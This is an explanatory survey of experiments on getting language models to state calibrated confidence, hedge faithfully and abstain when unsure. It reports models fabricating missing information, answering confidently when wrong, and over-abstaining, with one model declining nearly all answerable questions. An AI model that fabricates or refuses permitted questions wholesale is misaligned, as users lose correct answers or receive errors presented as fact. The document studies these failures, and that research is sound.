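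A blunt instruction can still help a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On a set of object-counting problems, only about half of the answers that GPT-3.5 marked as 100% certain were right under the ordinary prompt, compared with about 90% under the very cautious one. The instruction to lower confidence "on almost all" answers left room for exceptions, and GPT-3.5 chose them fairly well here. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Zhou and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method.

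Threatening models with punishment has had mixed results. Ding and colleagues told three image-and-text models that they would be punished for being certain and wrong. When the models gave an answer and their confidence in it together, the threat made their confidence match the outcome more often in six of nine combinations of model and question set, and less often in the other three. With Qwen2.5-VL, the threat raised the share of confident wrong answers on all three question sets.

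Prompt wording may do little to improve calibration on medical questions. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images. They tried several kinds of prompt, including step-by-step reasoning and warnings about penalties. None improved calibration consistently, though asking for several candidate answers was a partial exception.

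They then tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to the observed share of right answers. For open-ended questions, this cut the average calibration error of three mid-sized models from 0.419 to 0.042, whereas asking for several candidate answers only cut it to 0.356. Platt scaling needs a set of similar questions with known answers. Like the rescaling of token probabilities in the first section, it leaves AUROC unchanged.

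### Listing several answers first

Asking a model for alternative answers may lead it to account for them when it states its confidence in the first. Tian and colleagues asked for several guesses with a probability for each, which brought average confidence closer to accuracy but did little to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The request makes the reply somewhat longer but needs no extra call, so it fits easily into a system prompt.

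The benefit varies by model. When Zhou and colleagues tested the method with five guesses, it improved both the overall level of confidence and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones for GPT-3.5, but made both worse for Llama 3 70B. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that asking for all the figures together lets a model make them add up by simple arithmetic, which hides any conflict between its judgements.

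Their own method therefore asks about each alternative separately. Suppose a model knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. Asked on its own whether he was born in 1980, it may say 60%, and asked separately about 1990, it may say 60% again. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility, since merely mentioning a claim seems to raise the model's confidence in it. They correct for it by having the model generate wrong but plausible alternatives, called distractors, and rate each one independently. They then divide the original confidence *c*<sub>0</sub> by the total:

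$$c_{\text{norm}} = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j\right)}$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is the confidence in distractor *j*. The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is lower if the distractor repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer. A small separate model checks for both. In the example, the confidence in 1980 becomes 0.6/1.2, or 50%. Adding more dates would lower it further.

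The full method, DINCO, averages this figure with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. With five distractors and five samples, it improved both calibration and sorting over P(True) on trivia questions for all four models in the main comparison. This setup used about a third more computation than drawing ten samples.

A version for commercial models uses only their text output, and its results were less impressive. On SimpleQA, it gave GPT-4.1 a lower calibration error than simple agreement across ten samples (0.161 against 0.220), but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.605 against 0.750). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same trade-off, so a developer who wants to find the wrong answers would do better to ask the question ten times and check how often the answers agree.

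### Combining cautious and confident prompts

Zhou and colleagues didn't intend their five prompts to be used singly. SteerConf sends all five and checks how stable the replies are, on the theory that a model which knows an answer will give it with similar confidence whatever the tone of the request. The combined confidence is

$$c = \mu \times a \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

where *μ* is the mean of the five stated confidences, *σ* is their standard deviation, and *a* is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Suppose the stated confidences are 50%, 70%, 90%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 0.8, the agreement is 0.8 and the last factor is about 0.82, so the combined confidence is about 52%.

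With step-by-step reasoning, this method improved average calibration and sorting in all three models tested (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4), but it takes five calls per question. Its rule for choosing the final answer also lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8%, with slightly weaker calibration.

Much of the improvement in separating correct from incorrect answers may come from asking five times. In a comparison on five sets of questions, GPT-3.5's AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.730 when the same prompt was repeated, and to 0.754 with SteerConf, which varies the wording. The varied wording mattered more for Llama 3, whose AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.652 with repetition and to 0.745 with SteerConf.

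### Practice with feedback

A model can also receive a record of its past mistakes. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each model play 50 rounds of a game with four-option questions about common misconceptions. After each round, the model saw the correct option and a score that depended on its stated confidence *c*:

$$s_{\text{right}} = 30\log_2(4c), \qquad s_{\text{wrong}} = 30\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}$$

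An answer given with 25% confidence, the chance of a lucky guess, scores 0 whether it is right or wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only 5 points more, while a wrong one loses 100 more. On average, players score highest when they state their true probability of being right.

A transcript of the game, including notes such as "OVERCONFIDENT", then goes before every new question, and the prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step. A developer could put the transcript in a system prompt, but this would add many tokens to every request. The game also needs 50 practice questions with known answers, although ten rounds worked about as well in some tests.

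The full method lowered average calibration error from 0.311 to 0.130 across four models and three sets of questions. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to 0.166, while the game alone lowered it only to 0.279. Reasoning helped largely by making more answers correct. With the full method, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 13% to 82%, which brought it closer to the model's high confidence.

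The effect on sorting was smaller. Average AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.677, but reasoning without the game reached 0.692. With the full method, AUROC fell for the two models that were already best calibrated, from 0.720 to 0.684 for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 0.721 to 0.701 for gpt-oss-20B.

The models probably did not learn much from the scoring itself. In a smaller test, Fang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic rule with a linear one, under which the best strategy is to state maximum confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Yet average calibration error changed by only 0.011. The transcript probably helps mainly by showing the model that its confidence has been too high in general.

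The table compares the methods. The baselines differ, so the size of each change is more informative than a comparison between rows.

| Method | Test | Calibration error | AUROC | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing five candidates | GPT-3.5, five question sets | 0.250 → 0.178 | 0.564 → 0.652 | A longer reply |
| Listing five candidates | Llama 3 70B, the same sets | 0.122 → 0.186 | 0.565 → 0.541 | A longer reply |
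| Distractors and repeated samples (DINCO) | Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 → 0.097 | 0.817 → 0.879 | Five distractors, five samples and a small separate model |
| Five cautious-to-confident prompts (SteerConf) | GPT-4, seven question sets | 0.107 → 0.072 | 0.655 → 0.811 | Five calls per question |
| Practice game and reasoning (REHEARSE) | Four models, three question sets | 0.311 → 0.130 | 0.641 → 0.677 | 50 practice questions, a transcript in every prompt and longer replies |

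### Whether hedging words match a model's uncertainty

Most users never see a percentage. They see an answer that begins with "I think" or "It's probably", or one without any such words. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether this wording matches how much a model's answers vary. They scored a reply containing *n* claims as

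$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - k_i|$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is how decisive claim *i* sounds, from 0 to 1, and *k<sub>i</sub>* is the model's own confidence in it, measured by agreement across repeated samples. Suppose a model dates a battle to 1643 in half of its samples and gives other years in the rest. If it writes "The battle took place in 1643", with a decisiveness of 1, it scores 0.5. If it hedges so that the claim sounds about 50% certain, it scores 1.

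This measures whether a model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its answers, not their accuracy, so a perfectly faithful model could still state a mistake without hedging if it made the same mistake every time. But it would warn users about answers that change from one attempt to the next.

Yona and colleagues found that under ordinary prompts, models nearly always answered decisively, even when their answers varied a lot. Prompts that asked them to express uncertainty sometimes produced more hedges, but the hedges corresponded poorly to the answers that varied. A developer who reads a few transcripts could easily mistake the extra hedging for better calibration.

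*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models, tasks and prompts. Standard prompts brought only marginal gains, and some methods for matching confidence to accuracy made the hedging less faithful to the model's own uncertainty. The researchers then wrote prompts based on human metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. These improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time. Carefully designed instructions can therefore make hedging more faithful, though a simple request to hedge usually doesn't.

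## Experiments that instruct models to abstain when unsure

An instruction to abstain requires the model to decide whether to answer at all, whereas a model that hedges or gives a percentage still answers. The usual wording is something like "If you are not sure, say you don't know", and a stated scoring rule is a more exact version of the same request. Such instructions clearly change how often models abstain, but it is harder to show that they make models abstain on the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

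### Prompts that raise abstention

AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, provides good evidence that a system prompt can help models abstain. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, and the researchers used it to test 20 models. Some questions rest on a false premise or omit a necessary detail. Others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training.

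The researchers wrote a system prompt that described situations like these and encouraged models to abstain in them. Both ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, abstained more often with the prompt. Precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, did not fall significantly, so the models had not started to decline everything.

Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as a basic weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Many of the flaws in these questions are also evident from their wording, unlike a gap in a model's knowledge.

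Without the special prompt, results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of unanswerable questions to almost none on a set of medical cases. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. In Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with missing details. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made abstention worse.

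Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less when they should have, even in mathematics and science. Given a problem with information missing, they often invented it. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A larger reasoning budget made one of them, s1.1, more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The researchers suspect that rewarding models for definite correct answers teaches them to give definite answers.

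The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested newer models on exam questions that came with pictures. They made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of the picture or rewriting the question to ask for information the picture didn't contain.

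When the prompt allowed the models to abstain without pressing them to, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable questions. A stronger instruction that stated consequences for wrong answers raised this to 41.7%. With the same change, GPT-5's rate rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, and the rate for the open model Qwen 2.5-32B-VL rose from 4.0% to 18.2%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 1 percentage point for Claude, 6.5 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for Qwen.

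That is a good trade wherever a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one. However, all three models still answered most of the unanswerable questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried adding a second AI agent that checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". With Claude in both roles, correct abstention reached 82.9%, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell to 38.2%.

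### Fabricated answers and withheld answers

A model instructed to abstain when unsure may still fabricate an answer, or it may decline a question that it would have answered correctly. The error rate among the answers that users see does not measure how many of the withheld answers would have been correct.

To count both errors, researchers have to find out what the model would have said if it hadn't abstained. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did this with a two-stage test. The model first answers or says "I don't know". If it abstains, a second message makes it give its best guess, and the researchers grade that too. They then calculate the share of errors the model caught by abstaining and the share of right answers it kept, and combine them:

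$$J = \text{errors caught} + \text{right answers kept} - 1$$

A value of 1 means the model declined every question it would have got wrong and no others, and a value of 0 means its abstentions were unrelated to whether it would have been right.

Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all:

| What the model declines | Errors caught | Right answers kept | *J* | Wrong share of answers given |
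|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions at random | 40% | 60% | 0 | 50% |
| 35 it would get wrong, 5 it would get right | 70% | 90% | 0.6 | 25% |
| All 100 | 100% | 0% | 0 | none given |

The first two cases have the same coverage, so reporting only the abstention rate would make them look identical. Reporting the errors caught but not the correct answers lost would rank the useless model in the last row highest.

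Zong and colleagues found that a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain can produce results close to that last row. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. With the instruction, Llama 3 8B declined 99.8% of the questions. GPT-5 mini declined 71%, which prevented 88% of its errors but also withheld more than half of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined 30%.

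### Adding payoffs, a confidence figure and principles

Zong and colleagues instead propose I-CALM, a prompt with three parts. It asks for a confidence figure with each answer. It states the payoffs, which in the main test were 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, including telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. A developer could use such a prompt without training the model or having access to its internal activity.

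The table compares I-CALM with the plain instruction and a cut-off on stated confidence. For the cut-off, the researchers ranked the answers by stated confidence and kept just enough of the top ones to match I-CALM's coverage.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Errors caught | Right answers kept | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain instruction | 0.290 | 0.877 | 0.468 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence cut-off | 0.564 | 0.660 | 0.822 | 0.482 |
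| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.808 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain instruction | 0.704 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Confidence cut-off | 0.706 | 0.476 | 0.852 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 0.706 | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain instruction | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence cut-off | 0.447 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.275 |
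| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 0.447 | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.490 |

I-CALM beat the plain instruction on *J* for all three models. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the cut-off, but results varied widely, with gains of 78% for Llama 3 8B and 16% for Gemini and a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. In further tests, the full prompt had a higher *J* than two simpler versions in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. The models' underlying accuracy changed little, so the gains came mostly from better choices about which answers to show.

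Removing the parts one at a time showed how each affected GPT-5 mini. Without the request for a confidence figure, coverage fell from 56% to 25% and *J* from 0.44 to 0.30, so having to state a number seems to have kept the model from declining to answer too often. Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76% and *J* fell to 0.33. Without the principles, the share of given answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 42%. General appeals to honesty therefore helped somewhat here, at least when combined with the other two parts.

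However, GPT-5 mini did not use the payoffs to maximize its score. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. With the full prompt, 64.5% of the model's answers were right, so they averaged about 0.29 points each. An abstention scored 0.4, so the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Extreme payoffs make the mismatch clearer. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, a model following the rule would have needed to be more than 99% sure before answering. Yet the share of errors that GPT-5 mini caught barely changed, from 48.1% to 47.4%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share much more, to 77.6%. But the model should then have abstained on every question, since no answer could earn more than 1 point, and it still gave 67.7% of the right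 answers it had.

### Naming the reply and changing the threshold

A stated scoring rule both permits a model to abstain and sets how sure it must be to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two functions. Its main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion weights (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), taken from three stages of each model's post-training.

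Moon gave them short factual questions, each followed by a rule to abstain if the probability of being right was below *t*. The rule added that an abstention would earn *t* of the credit for a right answer. In half of the tests, the prompt also had the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 questions:

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
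|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, however, the value of the threshold had almost no effect, and raising it from 0.5 to a stricter 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

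Other changes of wording also mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the version with point penalties produced 24% abstention, while two paraphrases of the rule produced 35% and 10%. A line with no threshold that told models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer produced 55%.

Abstention could not rise much because it was already 93% at the lowest threshold. But four of the eight other open models Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the "I abstain" line, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

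With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of questions, but they got more than 80% of those right, compared with about 47% when they were told not to abstain. This suggests they were not declining questions at random. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy between the questions the models chose to answer and an equal number with the highest P(True). But the models answered far too few questions. At a threshold of 0.5, they gave about 6 right answers per 100 questions, when they could have given about 47 by answering everything.

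Moon then checked whether models' decisions on the same question were consistent across thresholds. A model that compares a stable estimate of its chance of being right with the threshold can't decline a question at 0.5 and answer it at 0.9. With the rule alone, decisions across five thresholds were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions. The share ranged from 1.4% for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3. Moon points out that the stated threshold might change a model's estimate, and that random variation could cause some reversals. Neither explanation would make the threshold a reliable way for a developer to control when a model abstains.

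In this experiment, the rules came after each question in the user's message, and the system prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant. Rules in the system prompt might work somewhat differently. Moon's evidence also comes from short factual questions and fairly small open models, the largest with 32 billion weights. The grading was careful, though, and the AI grader agreed with hand-checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of 240 replies.

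### Supplying the probability of being right

The small response to the threshold could mean that the models had no usable estimate of their own accuracy. Moon tested this by giving them one. On 50 questions, the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers and did not need to assess its own knowledge.

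Suppose the stated probability is 80%. The model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9. If the stated probability is 95%, it should give the answer both times. Moon combined such cases into a measure of how far decisions followed the threshold:

$$E = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in \{60,70,80,85\}} \bigl[P(c, 0.5) - P(c, 0.9)\bigr] \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in \{20,40,95\}} \bigl[P(c, 0.5) - P(c, 0.9)\bigr]$$

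Here *P*(*c*, *t*) is the model's probability of choosing to give the answer when the prompt states a *c*% chance of being right and a threshold of *t*. The threshold should change the decision in the first group of cases but not in the second. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average across the 12 versions was 0.037.

A low score doesn't always mean the rule had no effect, because a model that responds in the right places but only gradually can also score well below 1. When the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, the stated probability at which the final version of OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than abstain rose only from about 55% to about 68%.

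Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, which may be sensible if there was reason to doubt that probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.182, and Tülu 3's versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. The models could apply the rule to some extent when given only numbers, but hardly did so when the prompt included a real question and answer.

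Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded more strongly to the supplied probabilities, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 still changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Being able to compare a probability with a threshold evidently isn't enough if the model doesn't estimate the probability itself or doesn't use its estimate.

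### Penalties and options that make no difference to what a model knows

Commercial models show some of the same sensitivity to wording. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took multiple-choice mathematics questions and removed the correct option. The model could choose one of the remaining options or write "ABSTAIN". The main analysis included only questions that the model had solved in every run with the correct option present, to exclude those that were too hard for it.

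Even with the best instruction, which told models to abstain if no listed option was valid, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. Kim and Jung then varied the penalty and the instruction on six smaller commercial models. Changing the stated penalty for a wrong choice between 0.5, 1 and 2 points moved the rate of wrong choices by at most 1.5 percentage points. Replacing a bare statement of the penalties with the best instruction lowered the rate by 8 to 30 percentage points. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, for example, the rate fell from 31.2% to 9.1%.

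A general instruction about uncertainty helped much less. In three of the six models, the rate of wrong choices was at least slightly higher than with the penalties alone, and GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 41.1% to 48.2%. The models apparently benefited more from being told what might be wrong with the question than from being reminded to consider their own uncertainty.

The penalties in this study were too small to test thresholds well. A right answer earned 4 points, so the three penalties put the break-even probability at about 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that mistakenly thought it had a 50% chance of being right should have answered under all three. The flat response suggests that penalty size didn't matter over this range, but it doesn't show that the models ignored a penalty that should have changed their decisions.

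Offering models a way to abstain can also make them abstain too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models true-or-false logic problems, each of which had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

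The researchers then removed the option to abstain and asked the models the questions they had declined. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yet when asked in a separate test why they had abstained, the models described the question as unanswerable, rather than beyond their ability, at least 94.6% of the time.

Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular" had a similar effect. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers much of the abstention, and that models may be imitating its surface pattern. However, adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

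The 66% figure shows that the models had some useful information about the questions they declined, but not that they had most of the answers. A model would score 66% if it had the answers to only about a third of the questions and guessed the rest by tossing a coin. Whether it should have declined also depends on the threshold. Answering all of these questions would be better than abstaining on all of them at *t* = 0.5, but worse at *t* = 0.75. Ling and colleagues didn't state a threshold, so the models had no way to determine which policy the researchers wanted.

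### Leading models and stated penalties

Larger commercial models respond better to the threshold itself. For the Nature version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 every SimpleQA question, stating the scoring rule after each one. As the threshold rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the models abstained more in all cases but one.

The table shows the average score per question, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and the stated penalty for an error. Moon reproduces the last two columns for comparison with the open models.

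| Model | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5), stated | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75), stated | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9), stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At a penalty of 1, telling the models the rule improved the score of all four. At the two higher penalties, the models became more cautious, but not nearly enough, and all four scored below the zero they would have earned by always abstaining. A negative score at *t* = 0.9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

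Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer every question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the software replied "I don't know". This raised every model's score at every penalty. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1. The models' answers therefore contained information about their reliability that the models had not used when given only the scoring rule.

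Some models already choose their abstentions well without a special rule. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, abstained on most of the same questions by default. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it answered nearly all of them. Its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. On these figures, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right, so most of its usual abstentions were sensible. The result is also a warning about system prompts, because a single instruction not to abstain undid this caution.

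Other research suggests that large models respond only partially, at best, to instructions about when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that models abstained more at higher instructed thresholds but did not follow them closely. RiskEval, a 2026 study by Jiawei Wang and three colleagues, varied the stated penalty for wrong answers and, as summarised by Moon, found that abstention barely changed. Kim and Jung add that the models often did not use their stated confidence to decide when to abstain, even when a high penalty made abstaining the better choice. Applying a cut-off to the confidence figures afterwards improved the results, so at least part of the problem in RiskEval was that the models did not act on their own estimates.

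### Applying the threshold outside the prompt

Moon tried a similar remedy on the open models. Moon first told each model to answer and never abstain, then used a separate request to obtain P(True) for that answer. Software adjusted this probability using questions with known answers, and showed the answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold *t*. Coverage therefore can't rise when *t* does.

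| Threshold *t* | Coverage with "I abstain" line | Right, of those answered | Coverage with external threshold | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At *t* = 0.5, the external threshold scored higher than the prompt for all 12 versions, mainly because it let through many more answers. At 0.75, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. At 0.9, the external threshold scored slightly higher, but on the scale where an abstention earns *t*, both methods scored within 0.01 of always abstaining.

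These results depended on having suitable questions for the adjustment. When Moon adjusted P(True) using TriviaQA and applied the adjustment to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the external threshold did worse than always abstaining at *t* = 0.75. With the datasets swapped, the threshold was overcautious but still beat the prompt at *t* = 0.5. Without adjustment, P(True) was too high and the method performed badly. In one test on OLMo 3, the method did not beat always abstaining at *t* = 0.75 when adjusted on 100 questions with known answers, but it did with 200.

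### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the final version of OLMo 3 to follow the rule in the prompt, using 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model learned to answer when its adjusted P(True) was above the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Moon then tested it at thresholds not used in training.

The trained model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 31% at 0.5, 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and almost none at 0.9. Coverage should have fallen steadily as the threshold rose, but it increased between 0.3 and 0.5. The training examples may explain some of this, since they trained the model to answer only 3.3% of the questions at 0.9, so it had mostly learned to abstain whenever it saw that number.

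A second attempt with four training thresholds worked better. Coverage fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and contradictory decisions dropped from 14.6% of questions in the first attempt to 0.1%. At 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training, the model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions at new thresholds did not match the training rule closely enough. This was a single training run with more examples than before, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

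Training OLMo 3 to state better confidence figures failed. In two of three runs, it learned to say "29%" for about 99% of its answers. Qwen2.5-7B did better with both kinds of training. When Moon trained its decisions at only two thresholds, its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088, compared with 0 for always abstaining. The failures on OLMo 3 are therefore not evidence that training can't teach a model to follow a threshold.

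A small change to the prompt undid what OLMo 3 did learn. With a threshold of 0.75, the model from the first attempt answered 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. The model trained on four thresholds also went back to answering 93%, even though the added sentence concerned only the length of the reply and the threshold was still in the prompt.

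## Experiments that set the tone of answers and ask for accuracy

Many system prompts include instructions to be both confident and accurate, such as the first section's "Be confident and direct. Never make things up." A model can make every answer sound confident, but to avoid making things up it has to identify which answers are doubtful.

Telling a model to sound confident can also conflict with telling it to be accurate. The instruction to sound confident discourages hedges, low confidence figures and "I don't know", which are how users learn that an answer is doubtful. It could therefore hide the model's errors, increase them, or both.

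### A hundred questions

Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. When prompted not to fabricate, it checks its answers and withholds 25 of them, 18 wrong and 7 right. That leaves 75 answers, 12 of them wrong.

The developer then adds an instruction to sound confident. "I don't know" doesn't sound confident, so the model now withholds only 7 answers, 6 of which would have been wrong. Of the 93 answers it gives, 24 are wrong.

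| System prompt | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| "Do not fabricate" | 75 | 63 | 12 | 16% |
| "Do not fabricate" and "sound confident" | 93 | 69 | 24 | 26% |

With the confident prompt, the share of errors that the model catches drops from 60% to 20%, although its weights are the same. The confident prompt would still score higher on a test that counts only right answers, with 69 instead of 63. It lets through 18 more answers, 6 right and 12 wrong. These improve the overall score only if the penalty for an error is less than half the credit for a right answer.

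The instruction could instead change only the wording. The model would then withhold the same 25 answers, and 12 of the other 75 would still be wrong. Suppose that without the instruction, it would have hedged on 15 of those 75, including 8 of the wrong ones. A user could then have caught 8 errors by looking up only the hedged answers. Without the hedges, the user would have to look up all 75 to be sure of finding those 8. Hedged errors don't count as hallucinations, so removing the hedges raises the number of hallucinations from 4 to 12, even though the answers are just as accurate.

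A tone instruction might also change the answers themselves, so the model would no longer get 70 right even if it answered everything. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to know how many questions the model answers, how certain its answers sound, and how accurate it is when it has to answer every question.

### A direct test of both instructions

The obvious experiment, which no one seems to have published, is to ask a model the same questions under four system prompts: one that tells it to sound confident, one that tells it not to fabricate, one with both instructions, and one with neither.

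Its main result would be a difference between differences. If *W* is the number of wrong answers per 100 questions that the model presents as fact, the quantity to calculate is

$$I = (W_{\text{both}} - W_{\text{tone}}) - (W_{\text{accuracy}} - W_{\text{neither}})$$

*I* measures how much of the accuracy instruction's benefit the tone instruction removes. Suppose the model in the example above never hedges and the tone instruction has no effect on its own, so *W* is 30 with the tone instruction alone and with neither instruction. The accuracy instruction prevents 18 errors by itself but only 6 alongside the tone instruction, so *I* is 18 − 6 = 12. If the instructions didn't interfere, *I* would be 0.

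The researchers would also have to make the model answer the questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did, and have judges rate how certain each answer sounds. They should use several wordings of each instruction and keep the answers about the same length. Most of the questions should have no visible flaw, so that the model can't just look for a missing detail. A fifth prompt could ask for a confident tone only where the model is likely to be right, which is probably what most developers mean when they ask for confidence.

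Existing studies cover parts of this design. They test prompts that demand an answer, ask for persuasive delivery or brevity, or assign an expert role, but they usually don't include a matching set of prompts about accuracy.

### Prompts that demand an answer

A small experiment in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) comes closest to testing both instructions together. It included ten unanswerable questions with instructions that demanded confident answers. GPT-4o-mini answered five of them under an ordinary prompt, and none when the system prompt told it to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Under the second prompt, it declined only one of ten answerable questions.

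An instruction to abstain can therefore override a demand for confidence. But the test used only ten questions, and Hintsanen did not ask the same ten without the demand. Judging by the totals, GPT-4o-mini answered only one of ten other unanswerable questions under the ordinary prompt, so the demand may have made it answer more often. Differences between the questions could also explain the gap.

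The task was also easier for the model than judging what it had learned, because it could check whether the supplied text contained the answer. In a separate test with no supporting text, the same kind of instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline all 100 questions about common misconceptions. They presumably could have answered some correctly, so they probably declined because the text was missing.

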